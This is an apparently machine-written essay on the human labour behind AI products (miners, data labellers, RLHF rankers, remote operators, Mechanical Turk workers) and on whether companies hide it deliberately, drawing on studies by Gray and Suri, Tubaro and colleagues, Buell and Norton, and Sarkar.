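# Hidden Human Labour in AI Products: Why They Are Presented as Autonomous and Whether the Concealment Is Deliberate

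## The human work in AI products and the ways it goes unseen

Products that use artificial intelligence (AI) depend on human work at every stage. People mine the metals, build and repair the machines, write the software, label the data the software learns from and screen out violent material. For some products, they also step in while a customer is using them. Companies usually present the product, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car, as working by itself. People disagree about why the workers go unmentioned. Companies may leave them out deliberately, since a product that seems to need no human work can look more impressive and more valuable. Or the omission may be a side effect of outsourcing, of how engineers build software, and of sales habits much older than AI. The reason may differ between a miner and a person who secretly types a chatbot's replies.

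### A chatbot, from the mine to the reply

A chatbot runs on specialised chips in data centres, so the work behind it begins with the miners who dig out copper and other metals. Factory workers make the chips, mount them on boards and assemble the servers, and technicians install the servers and replace the ones that fail. Accounts of AI seldom go back this far, but in 2018 Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler published a map of the human labour in Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. According to the design essay *Alexa's Body*, the map includes pit mines.

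These machines run a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Engineers design the model and gather the text, mostly from the internet. Data work, which comes next, means producing, labelling, ranking, checking or filtering the data and outputs of AI systems. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (2026), an article about data workers, describes the stages in order. First, human moderators help decide what to remove from the text, because automatic filters miss much that depends on context. Workers then write good answers to difficult questions, and engineers train the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

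After writing example answers, workers judge the model's own. The model produces several answers to one question and a worker ranks them. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs, and engineers use a great many such comparisons to train a second model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The workers' judgements slightly shift a vast number of numerical settings, and an engineer with full access to the finished model would struggle to identify any one ranker's contribution. Some of the invisibility therefore comes from the method itself, whatever a company chooses to say about it.

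The work continues after a product is released. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) counts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as unpaid checking that companies would otherwise have to buy. Software has also taken over part of the labelling. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that AI labellers could prevent the mistakes people make when tired or inattentive, and that some researchers fear the loss of human perspectives if AI replaces human labellers. It still describes the human labour as largely invisible.

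### A driverless taxi

The taxi's chain starts in the same mines and chip factories and adds a car plant, with its batteries, cameras and laser sensors. Engineers write the software that plans a path and controls the wheels. The software must recognise a cyclist before it can plan a path around one, and it learns to recognise cyclists from labelled examples. Labelling, or annotation, means attaching the answer the software should learn to give to a piece of data, such as marking a shape as a pedestrian or a road sign.

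*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) describes how detailed image labelling had become by the end of the 2010s. A worker might draw a rectangle or a three-dimensional box around each car, or assign every pixel of the picture to an object. Often software made a rough first attempt and the worker corrected the edges. Labelling every pixel of a picture cost a few dollars, while drawing rectangles cost less than ten cents. Computers had by then become good at telling a dog from another animal, and the buyers of labels were using workers for the details that computers still missed.

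Once the taxi carries passengers, other workers clean, charge and repair it between rides. Remote helpers advise the car when it cannot resolve a situation by itself. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), citing testimony to the US Senate, reports that some of Waymo's helpers work from the Philippines.

### Outsourcing firms, task platforms and subcontractors

The engineers in both chains are well known and well paid. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), they make up only a small fraction of the people who produce AI, and data workers do most of the labour. AI companies reach these workers mainly through outsourcing firms or task platforms. An outsourcing firm hires staff, organises their shifts and delivers finished labels to the client. A task platform is a website, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post tiny tasks and registered workers take them one at a time as independent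 contractors.

In practice, a single task can pass through several of these arrangements. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe an example in *Ghost Work* (2019). Kala, who works from her bedroom in Bangalore, gets her tasks through an outsourcing company that supplies staff to a task platform Microsoft built for its own use. One day she had to decide whether a line of text contained adult content. She asked her two teenage sons for help, and together they decided it did not. The platform, the outsourcing company and Kala all stood between the boys and whichever Microsoft engineer used that answer, so the boys' work went unseen without anyone having to write something misleading.

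The software that connects programmers to platform workers adds to the distance. Programmers send tasks through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one piece of software uses to call on another. In the code, a request that a person will answer looks much like one that a computer will answer. Gray and Suri recognise that this is convenient for programmers, but also that it turns the worker into one more function that returns a result.

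### Silence, implication and denial

Obscured labour is human work that a product depends on but that its presentation leaves out, plays down or denies. The presentation includes advertising, packaging, the screen the customer sees, public demonstrations, and what the company tells investors and officials. Because this definition is broad, it needs to distinguish degrees of obscurity.

The mildest way this work goes unseen is through silence, as when a chatbot's web page lists its price and features but doesn't mention the people who ranked its answers. Implication leads a reasonable customer to conclude that nobody, or hardly anybody, is involved, even though every statement may be true. Playing down the work is a form of implication. Denial is a false statement that no person does the task, or that software does what people in fact do. A student told Tubaro and colleagues about an internship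 at a French start-up that sold luxury travel recommendations. The company advertised a system that worked out its customers' tastes from social media, but by his account it used no machine learning and sent all of the work to people in Madagascar. This is one intern's account of an unnamed firm, but if he was right, the advertising was false and counts as denial.

Whether a firm has made a false statement about the human work in its product is a fairly clear-cut test, and it bears on intent. A firm can leave the work unmentioned out of habit, or imply without much thought that there is none by copying how other firms describe similar products. It is harder to deny the work by accident, though this does happen when the person writing the advertisement has never learned how the product works.

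The most famous attempt to pass off human work as a machine's predates computers. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Habsburg court in Vienna a life-size figure in Ottoman dress that sat at a cabinet and played chess. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors to show spectators clockwork and apparently empty space. A human player sat inside, moved out of view as each door opened, and worked the figure's arm. The Turk, as people called it, toured for decades, and Amazon later named a task platform after it.

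### When the work happens and who cannot see it

Past labour is work that people complete before the customer uses the product, such as labelling a training set or soldering a board. Live labour is work that someone does while the customer is using it. The claim "it works by itself" can be true of a product that required a great deal of past labour. For example, thousands of people may have shaped a chatbot that now answers without any of them. The claim is false if the product depends on live labour, and the customer may then be wrong about what the software can currently do and about who is looking at his face or reading his messages.

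In the introduction to their book, Gray and Suri reconstruct an identity check at Uber, the ride-hailing company. A driver in Chicago has shaved off his beard, so his pre-shift photo no longer matches the one on file. Uber's software flags the account and sends both photos to a task platform. A woman in Hyderabad compares them against a countdown timer and approves him just as he reaches his passenger. Neither the passenger nor the driver learns of her check. Gray and Suri spent time with workers like her but did not watch this exchange. They estimate that such checks occurred in one of every hundred US pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day at the time.

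Williams and Miceli take up the researcher Noopur Raval's question of how, and for whom, data work is invisible, and the answer varies a good deal between audiences. Platforms openly promote their workers to AI companies. Lionbridge, one of the large suppliers in Tubaro and colleagues' survey, advertised "Machine intelligence, powered by humans". The same labour can therefore be a selling point to AI companies and go unmentioned in advertising to their customers, which makes it hard to believe that the whole industry is unaware of it. However, a supplier's awareness does not show that the company selling the chatbot decided to conceal the work.

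The evidence on investors is less clear. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 European start-ups with a reputation for AI and found evidence of AI that fitted their business in about 60 per cent of them. The review does not establish that people were secretly doing the work at the other 40 per cent, although writers on hidden labour, including Williams and Miceli, often cite that figure as a sign of it. A start-up with no AI may run on ordinary software, and the review did not count human stand-ins. For regulators, *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* describes something closer to inattention, since laws on AI protect the people who use the product and mostly leave out those who label its data. Officials who have never asked about these workers can be unaware of them without anyone having deceived them.

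Even a firm's own engineers may not know who does this work. When Gray arrived at Microsoft Research, she asked colleagues who did their labelling. She told The Verge that some did not know, and others did not want to know because they worried that they might find bad working conditions. This complicates any simple account of concealment, since it suggests that a company can keep the public uninformed while much of its own staff is uninformed too. Avoiding the answer is no excuse, however, because people who do so usually suspect something already.

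Last, the workers themselves may not know what they are contributing to. A 25-year-old told Tubaro and colleagues that he had circled tomatoes in pictures of salads. He assumed the task was useful to someone but had no idea who. Another worker on the same task understood that it was for a nutrition app.

### Invisible work, ghost work, heteromation, fauxtomation

Several older terms describe parts of this subject. They differ in which workers they include and in whether they apply only when someone is hiding the work, though writers often use them interchangeably.

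The term *invisible work* did not originate with AI. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, start from the premise that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators they notice depends on the setting. A domestic servant may work in full view of a family that treats her as a non-person. A nurse's work fades into the background of a hospital. Other work happens backstage. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, which introduces the journal issue containing Star and Strauss's paper, adds that visibility depends on the viewer's place in an organisation and is neither good nor bad in itself. *Mechanisms of invisibility* (2017) sorts the causes into cultural, legal and spatial ones: people do not regard an activity as work, the law does not, or it happens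 where nobody looks. On any of these accounts, the work of a miner or a manager can be invisible without anyone having intended it.

*Ghost work* is narrower, though Gray and Suri do not always define it the same way. Their book applies the name to an "opaque world of employment" behind apps, websites and AI systems, which they describe as often intentionally hidden. In TNW's *The invisible labor powering Silicon Valley* (2020), Gray emphasizes conditions that "devalue or hide" the worker, and says that nothing is inherently wrong with the tasks or with hiring people for them. In an interview about the book, she told the journalist Karen Hao that the work arguably becomes ghost work when the product's promise is that there are no humans in the loop. Under this third definition, but not the second, a change in advertising could end ghost work without changing anyone's pay. All three definitions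 cover only work that a firm can send out over the internet, so they exclude the people who assemble servers and the mechanic who replaces a taxi's sensor.

The term *heteromation* comes from the informatics scholars Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who contrasted it with automation in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014). Automation is meant to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, while heteromation pushes critical tasks back onto end users, without whom the system would not function. Their 2017 book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, defined it as profiting from cheap or unpaid work that people do through computer networks. Their blog post from the same year, *Automation and Heteromation*, lists online reviews, citizen science, computer gaming, paid microtasks and supermarket customers scanning their own groceries. Those customers know they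 are doing the work, so heteromation need not be hidden. Well-paid work falls outside the definition even if a company conceals it. *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (Nemer and Sobral, 2025) applies the term to moderators, annotators and fact-checkers, who are mostly paid workers, which brings its current use closer to ghost work.

The writer Astra Taylor coined *fauxtomation* in *The Automation Charade* (2018) for apparent automation that relies on unseen or unpaid human work. She writes that fauxtomation reinforces the illusion that machines are smarter than they are, and that "by definition it aims to disguise the real character of the work". Because this definition includes intent, calling a product fauxtomation assumes that the concealment is deliberate, which makes the term a poor tool for investigating whether it is. The term *obscured labour* describes a presentation and what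 it omits without assuming a motive.

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville examine what workers do for AI systems. They studied microtasks in France in 2017 and 2018, using 908 completed questionnaires from one French platform, interviews with workers there and elsewhere, and a survey of how platforms advertise. They identified three roles. A trainer prepares data, by recording sentences for a voice assistant or marking tomatoes. A verifier checks what a working system has produced. One woman, for example, spent six months listening to recordings from a voice assistant and correcting its transcriptions. An imitator does some or all of the task in place of the software.

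Trainers do past labour, imitators do live labour, and verifiers can do either. The woman with the recordings worked after the user had already received an answer, so her corrections were past labour for users of the next version. At Julie Desk, a French company that sold an email assistant for arranging meetings, operators approved each message before it went out, so their verification was live. The roles also overlapped there. The founders began by answering every request by hand for eight months while they looked for patterns to program. By 2016 the software got about 80 per cent right and people corrected the rest. An operator who rewrote a reply before the customer saw it was verifying and, for that message, more or less imitating.

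Platforms were also more open about some roles than others. They advertised training work as their main business, kept quiet about imitation and did not present verification as a distinct service. Tubaro and colleagues attribute this reticence partly to concern for reputation, because customers may feel deceived when a supposedly automatic product turns out to rely partly on human work, and because people who check outputs sometimes hear or read private material. If they are right, platforms disclose least about the work that would most damage their reputation. This is their interpretation, however, and they do not report any platform admitting to it.

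### Four hard cases

Suppose a lift attendant sits in a concealed compartment and works the winch whenever a passenger presses a button. His labour is live, and the panel of buttons implies that a machine is doing the work. A plate reading "automatic" would explicitly deny his role. Joanne McNeil's novel *Wrong Way*, which she discusses in Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks*, has nearly the same arrangement, with a driver in a secret compartment of a "driverless" car. Both cases clearly fit the definition. A real lift usually has an alarm button that connects passengers to a person somewhere else. That person also does live work out of sight, but nobody has obscured it, because everyone in the lift understands what the button is for. A product can therefore rely on occasional remote help and still be presented honestly.

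Workers can be out of sight without their labour being obscured. A wall hides a restaurant's cooks while they work, which is the backstage of Star and Strauss, but the whole presentation of a restaurant depends on there being cooks, and some restaurants put the chef's name over the door. If the kitchen instead heats up factory meals and the menu calls them home-made, the restaurant does obscure the factory workers' labour, by giving the credit to other people rather than to a machine.

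Users who solve CAPTCHAs are harder to classify. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs, that a website uses to tell people from programs. Williams and Miceli describe how one version, reCAPTCHA, also used the answers to train AI. Users know they are clicking, but the only reason they see on the screen is security, so they are both the workers and the deceived customers. The term "heteromation" fits them well, but "ghost work" fits badly because nobody hired them. Their clicking can count as labour because the definition is based on whether a product depends on the work, and a product can depend on millions of such clicks together, even if one user's three seconds seem too slight to call labour.

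The hardest case for the definition is the compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run. People wrote it, but it runs without them and without any mention of them. Read literally, the definition counts this as obscured labour in the degree of silence, and it must then count the labour behind bread and bicycles too. Dropping silence from the definition would solve this, but it would also exclude the people who ranked a chatbot's answers wherever a company merely fails to mention them. Silence obscures only what the audience does not already know. Every programmer knows that somebody wrote the compiler, but far fewer of a chatbot's users could guess that workers ranked its answers by hand.

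## The norm that a finished product stands alone

The finished-product norm is the expectation that a product on sale shows no trace of the people who made it and needs no reference to them. People judge most of what they buy this way. Programmers, for example, don't consider a compiler incomplete because it doesn't name the people who wrote it. The first part of the norm is a standard of workmanship. A new car should have no greasy handprints on its seats, and it made news when a buyer found a factory worker's photographs on a new iPhone. The second part concerns what the seller has to tell the buyer. A product can meet one part without meeting the other. A concert piano has a flawless finish but carries its maker's name, while a hand-thrown bowl may show the potter's thumb marks and be sold without any mention of the potter. With AI products, the dispute is mostly about what sellers tell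 buyers, since nobody wants to find a labeller's mistakes in a chatbot's answer.

### Marx's blunt knife

The best-known account of how work disappears into a product comes from Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). A blacksmith forges, Marx writes, and the product is a forging. The worker's movement has become a fixed quality of the product, and the next person to use it has no reason to think about that movement. It makes no difference to a spinner, while spinning, that somebody grew the flax. A faulty product, such as a blunt knife or weak thread, will "forcibly remind us of Mr. A., the cutler, or Mr. B., the spinner". In a good product, the labour that made it useful "has apparently vanished".

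Marx's remark about the knife is different from his claim about commodity fetishism, which comes earlier in the book. The remark appears in a passage that sets capitalism aside and describes work as it would go on in any society, so a household that sharpened its own knives would forget the sharpening too. Commodity fetishism belongs to societies in which people produce for a market. Producers deal with each other mainly by exchanging products, so a relation between people's work looks like a property of the things. A coat seems to be worth twenty yards of linen much as it weighs three pounds. Stamping the cutler's name on the blade would remind people of his work, but it would not remove the fetishism, because the knife's price would still look like a fact about the knife.

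*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), by the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest, applies the language of fetishism to AI. It defines AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's mental work, and it grades artefacts by how much human labour they hide. An abacus hides none, while a digital computer hides a good deal compared with the people, once called computers, who used to do the sums. On this view, a product can be finished without hiding any labour, so the hiding needs further explanation.

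Marx's point about faults, that a blunt knife makes its user think of the cutler, fits AI rather badly. When a chatbot invents a court case, people say it "hallucinated", a word that Guest, following other critics, rejects as misleading because it treats software as a mind. The error makes users think about the machine, or perhaps the company, and hardly ever about the people who ranked the chatbot's answers.

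### Black boxes and seamless interfaces

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, called a similar process black-boxing. *Pandora's Hope* (1999) describes how technical work becomes invisible through its own success. While a machine runs well, people attend only to its inputs and outputs. Latour's example is an overhead projector that breaks down. When repairers open it, what had been a single object becomes many parts, each with its own history. A programmer who sends tasks to a labelling platform through an API treats the workers as the inside of a black box. However, the projector's makers finished their work long before anyone used it, while the woman in Hyderabad who compares two photographs of an Uber driver is working as the product runs. When she does her job well, nobody has a reason to look for her.

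Latour was describing what tends to happen to machines that work, and some interface designers have made it their aim. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life. A seamless interface lets people finish a task without noticing where one system stops and another begins, as when a phone moves from a home network to a mobile one during a call. Users usually want this. It also gives designers a reason to smooth over the join between software and a person, as they would between two programs, without any wish to hide a worker. Weiser later advocated "beautiful seams", joins that users can see and use.

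### From the norm to silence

A company that never mentions its data workers could defend itself like this:

1. Goods sell on what they do.
2. Buyers do not expect a list of the people who made them.
3. AI products are goods.
4. So a company that says nothing about the workers misleads nobody.

People buy some things partly for how they were made. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, having estimated $10,000. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the auction house promoted it as the first algorithm-generated portrait to come to auction and described it as "not the product of a human mind". A Paris collective called Obvious had selected and printed the image. The software had learned from old paintings, and Obvious appears to have reused, with light changes, code by a 19-year-old named Robbie Barrat,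 who received none of the money. Nobody can say how much the story added to the price, but Christie's was clearly selling it along with the picture. On a smaller scale, a firm that advertises its product as AI is also selling the method as well as the result, so who did the work is part of what the firm is describing to buyers.

Buyers expect a list of makers in some trades but not in others. Feature films end with several minutes of names, including the drivers and caterers. Scientific papers often state who did what. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), for example, credits one author, by initials, with the software and the formal analysis, and both authors with the writing. A shirt label names a country but not the people who made the shirt. These customs come more from bargaining and habit than from the nature of the product. American film studios of the 1900s mostly left their actors unnamed,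 until stars and later unions changed that.

Buyers may also fail to ask about the labour behind a product because nobody has told them about it. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) points out that most Europeans who ate Caribbean sugar in the eighteenth century had never seen even a picture of a plantation. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox told British readers that eating a pound of sugar was in effect eating two ounces of human flesh. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson later estimated that some 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar, though they too had not expected to be told who made it.

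The claim that AI products are goods fails when people do the work while the product is being used. A customer of Julie Desk, the scheduling assistant with human operators, was receiving a service from a person, and people ordinarily expect to know that. The automat, a twentieth-century American restaurant where diners took plates of food from a wall of coin-operated compartments, is a less clear case. Sarkar calls it a Wizard of Oz operation, because its success depended on hiding the cooks and dishwashers behind the wall. That seems a little harsh, since diners presumably knew that somebody had cooked their food, whereas an email from a scheduling assistant gives no sign that a person was involved.

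Even for past labour, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. If buyers do not expect a list of workers' names, a company may leave it out, but its silence can still mislead customers who would be surprised to learn that the workers exist. Whether the norm also explains why firms conceal work unintentionally is a separate question from what it excuses.

### When customers can see the effort

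Five experiments in *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) suggest that customers often like to see effort, which casts doubt on the idea that companies hide work because customers prefer not to see it. In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip on a mock travel website. Some got results at once. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or a bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received the same results. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

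In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites that gave the same results, one instantly and one after a delay, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its search in progress, 62 per cent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 per cent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42 and 23 per cent.

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion and attribute it to gratitude: customers who see effort feel that they owe something in return, so they value the service more. The third experiment, with 143 people, tested whether information alone would have the same effect. Some participants read a list of about a hundred sites before a 30-second wait with a plain bar. Compared with participants who watched the running display, they believed that the website had searched more sites, but they valued the service less (4.49 against 5.13). In the fourth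 experiment, with 116 people, the site claimed to search either 3 sources or 36. Participants noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect how much they valued the service.

The fifth used a mock dating site with 280 participants and found that the effect could reverse. Participants who got an attractive match after a 15-second wait with visible effort rated the service 4.06, compared with 3.34 for instant results, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the match was unattractive, visible effort made the service look incompetent, and its rating was 2.47, compared with 3.24 for instant results.

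All five experiments displayed work attributed to a website rather than a person. In a mock-up, no search for flights took place at all, which is why Buell and Norton warn that faking effort comes close to an ethical line. In a follow-up, *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015) studied the effects of making people visible. In their laboratory studies, customers who could watch the process thought the employees worked harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Employees who could see the customers were more satisfied with their work and more willing to put in effort.

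The underlying psychology is less certain. According to a related idea, the effort heuristic, people judge a poem or a painting to be better if they think it took longer to make. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records one replication, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They confirmed one of the original experiments, failed to confirm a second, and got an unclear result when they repeated the second. This bears only indirectly on Buell and Norton, who measured reactions to a service rather than judgements of art.

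Studies with AI-made work point in a similar direction. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 70 university students, of whom 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Process videos and records of time spent raised their opinion of a work most, and helped AI-made works too. The sample is small, and the students did not actually have to pay. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews a larger body of research with similar findings, including a study in which identical texts were rated far higher when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI", and 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust.

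If customers like visible effort and prefer human work, a firm that hides its workers seems to give up an advantage. Managers may not know the research, or may be thinking of a different audience. Sarkar proposes two incentives for hiding the work: it gives the product an aura of magic for consumers, and it gives investors the impression that the business can grow without hiring more people. None of the experiments tested how investors respond to a product, or showed customers badly paid people doing distressing work. Safa, in *The Illusion of AI*, quotes a journalist's suggestion that users might abandon the platforms if they saw what digital workers do all day, but that is a guess unsupported by measurement.

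The gratitude explanation also applies unevenly to AI work. Buell and Norton expect effort to count most when a service is tailored to the individual customer. A worker who ranked answers a year ago did it for nobody in particular, so customers might feel little gratitude if a chatbot company mentioned her. An operator correcting a customer's email is working for that customer, so showing the operator's effort should produce the most gratitude. Yet Tubaro and colleagues found that platforms say little about people who do the software's task, and customers' indifference to effort cannot explain that. Many chatbots do list the web pages they are consulting while the user waits. Whatever their designers intended, this is very close to Buell and Norton's travel site, where the visible effort was also the software's.

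### Credit when the AI is an "agent"

Epstein and colleagues tested whether the way people describe an AI changes who gets credit. They told participants (almost 600, according to the Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art*) how a work of AI art came about. The story had four human roles: an artist who trained the algorithm, a curator who chose the picture, a technologist who created the learning algorithm, and a "crowd" whose labour produced the material it learned from. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

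The first study measured how humanlike each participant took the AI to be. Those above the median gave it more responsibility than those below (4.75 against 3.03), and the link was stronger when there was a fine to pay. Those above the median also assigned more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd, and about as much to the artist as the other participants did. These results are less clear-cut than the Max Planck Society's summary, which said that people who humanised the AI wanted recognition to go to it and not to the people involved.

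The second study varied the wording, because a correlation cannot show that the description affects people's judgments. About half the stories presented the AI as a tool used by an artist, and the rest presented it as an artist itself. Participants who read the second version held the artist less responsible, and the AI and the technologist more responsible. When they divided about $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, they also gave the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. The crowd's share did not change significantly. Under both descriptions, the artist received the largest share and the crowd the smallest.

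So describing an AI as an agent shifts credit, though partly from one person to another. An AI company can gain from this, since the technologist is the person in the story who most resembles it. But the experiment measures how readers respond to a description and doesn't show why anyone chooses it. The participants were also Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who may have had their own views on how much credit a crowd deserves.

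### Sarkar's case against "collaboration"

By December 2022, Google Scholar listed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase "human-AI collaboration". Sarkar thinks the phrase denies data labellers credit. In his example, Adobe's programmers get credit for Photoshop, and a designer who uses it gets credit for the picture. An AI system also relies on labellers, who have shown the software by example how to do the job. A designer who calls this software a collaborator acknowledges that part of the work came from elsewhere, but credits the machine for it. Sarkar calls this "really human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". He would prefer that people call AI a tool, since nobody describes a carpenter as collaborating with a hammer.

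Sarkar's historical parallel is Antoine, an enslaved gardener in Louisiana who worked out how to graft pecan trees and developed a nut with a shell thin enough to crack by hand. A later owner of the plantation exhibited the pecans in Philadelphia in 1876, and they won an award. Sarkar grants that data work is far less coercive than plantation slavery, and that researchers who speak of collaboration usually mean well, because they want to move away from talk of machines replacing people.

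Sarkar also quotes the founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, who compares his staff to the builders of the Burj Khalifa. The engineer gets all the credit, he says, and the labourers are satisfied with their wages. His comparison applies the finished-product norm to labelling. Sarkar replies that labelling is a poor match for construction work because it takes judgement directed at one particular system, and he adds in a footnote that the builders may deserve more credit too. The footnote is the better answer, because plenty of construction work takes judgement and the first reply depends on denying this.

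The best reply to Sarkar is that calling AI a "tool" does not help the labeller either. By his own account, the tool model has room for a toolmaker and a user. The labeller is neither, unlike Marx's forgotten cutler, who made a tool. Epstein and colleagues' results fit this reply: the "tool" wording raised the artist's share of the money and left the crowd's share about the same. The results support Sarkar's view that words redistribute credit, but they contain no evidence that labellers would gain from the word he prefers. Sarkar partly concedes the point, writing that a change of terms will not solve everything and that anyone who keeps the language of partnership should acknowledge the people whose skills the system replays.

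"Replays" is also out of date. Sarkar wrote that automatic feedback suits only highly constrained settings such as games, and that human labels would always be needed elsewhere. Developers have since used automatic checks to train models on a great deal of mathematics and programming, so a current model can do things that no labeller demonstrated. Labellers deserve credit for part of what it does, but how much is hard to establish. Guest objects to the tool comparison for a different reason, arguing that someone sawing wood often puts in more labour than the saw's maker did, whereas a chatbot's user contributes little beyond the prompt. If she is right, calling a chatbot a tool gives its user too much credit.

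Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues knew about the crowd only because the story they read mentioned it. They gave the crowd some credit, though the smallest share. Most chatbot users have never heard of the labellers, so they cannot credit them, whatever word they use for the software.

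## How products are made to look autonomous

### What the customer sees

Most people learn about a product's workers, if at all, from what its designers put on the screen. Lilly Irani, who studies technology and work at the University of California, San Diego, used to design such screens at Google. The company checked that advertisements in its search results did not lead to pornography or alcohol sales. Its software could not decide some cases with confidence, so Google hired people in India to review them. Irani designed the page that advertisers saw while they waited. She recalls in *Difference Work*, a conversation with Monika Sengul-Jones, that the page had to explain that Google was checking the link without letting customers know that people were doing it.

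The page hid live labour from a paying customer. It could do this by implication, without a false statement, because Google was indeed checking the link. Irani suspects that the customer credited "some magical algorithms", and she thinks this impression was good for Google's share price. That is her inference, and she does not report who set the requirement or what reason they gave. The wording may simply have been conventional, as when a bank writes "we are reviewing your application" without specifying whether a clerk or a program is doing it, or Google may not have wanted advertisers to argue with the reviewers. Still, if Irani remembers the job correctly, the page was designed to leave the people out, which is harder to explain as an oversight than if nobody had considered whether to mention them.

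Google's engineers also saw little of these workers. Irani describes temporary staff who processed data but had no access to the main campus, and colleagues in India whom the engineers in California knew only through a screen. She thinks this distance helped the engineers keep believing they were making the world a better place.

Human work is even harder to detect in email than on a web page, because every message looks alike. Microsoft researchers built a scheduling assistant that users emailed as they would a secretary. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) explains that software did the steps it could and people did the rest. The paper's subtitle includes the words "humans in the loop", so Microsoft was not hiding these workers from other researchers.

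### A function call that a person answers

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the task platform that Amazon named after the chess-playing hoax, opened in November 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Programmers could use it without ever visiting its website. Suppose a company wanted to know the colour of the car in each of 10,000 photographs. According to Amazon's developer guides, AWS's *Creating a HIT* and AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, and an article that two Amazon staff, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, wrote for the programmers' magazine ACM Queue in 2006, it worked like this:

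1. A programmer wrote the question, set a price of one cent or more for each answer, and chose how many workers should answer it. The company deposited the money, plus a fee for Amazon that was then 10 per cent.
2. The company's program sent the command CreateHIT once for each photograph, along with a title, a description and the question. HIT stands for "human intelligence task".
3. A worker found the task on Amazon's website, accepted it, looked at the photograph and entered "red".
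4. The company's program checked back from time to time until the answers were ready, then collected them. If it had asked for five answers and three agreed, it could accept the majority's.
5. The program sent ApproveAssignment, which paid the worker, or RejectAssignment, which did not.

Barr and Cabrera wrote that to the company's program this "looks very much like any remote procedure call", the standard way for one computer to run a function on another. The main differences were that an answer took longer and somebody had to be paid for it. One blogger, in *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005), called it "the ultimate irony" that Amazon had written an API that invokes humans, and other programmers joked about a "remote person call".

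Amazon jokingly called Mechanical Turk "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did work that seemed to be done by a machine. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) explained that people were still far better than the most powerful computers at simple tasks such as identifying objects in photographs. That was true in 2005 but has long since stopped being true. By 2023, companies that paid for human work on the platform could receive AI output instead. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a Swiss study that found up to 46 per cent of the platform's workers using AI models to do their tasks.

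Amazon openly advertised more than 500,000 workers to its customers, but the programming interface hid who they were. *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) reports that customers received each answer with the time taken and a string of letters and numbers that identified the worker. Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president in charge of the platform, told Irani that showing so little saved employers from needless decisions and protected workers from discrimination by race or gender. This is a serious argument, since employers might well have rejected some people because of their names or photographs. But discrimination was still possible because employers could filter workers by country, and Irani heard a group of young engineers joke about blocking anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket.

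Employers also had a financial reason to keep their distance from workers. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned tasks in bulk, told Irani that the time he spent looking at a worker's email cost more than he had paid the worker. At a few cents a task, no employer could afford to get to know the people doing the work. Irani argues elsewhere that this ignorance was part of the appeal, because a programmer could try out ideas on thousands of people as easily as testing a line of code.

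Barr and Cabrera wrote that their service, like the original Turk, "presents a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract" the human intelligence inside it. Programmers learn abstraction, which means treating something as a black box, as good practice. The phrase makes concealing and abstracting sound like almost the same act. The article explains to programmers exactly who does the work, so the phrase isn't a confession. But an interface that hides the details from programmers also lets them hide from their customers that people are involved at all. Pew Research Center examined the tasks on the platform in December 2015 and found that the most common kind, 37 per cent of the groups of tasks, was copying information from an image, often a sales receipt. The people who photographed those receipts quite possibly had no idea that a stranger would read them.

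### Names, voices and job titles

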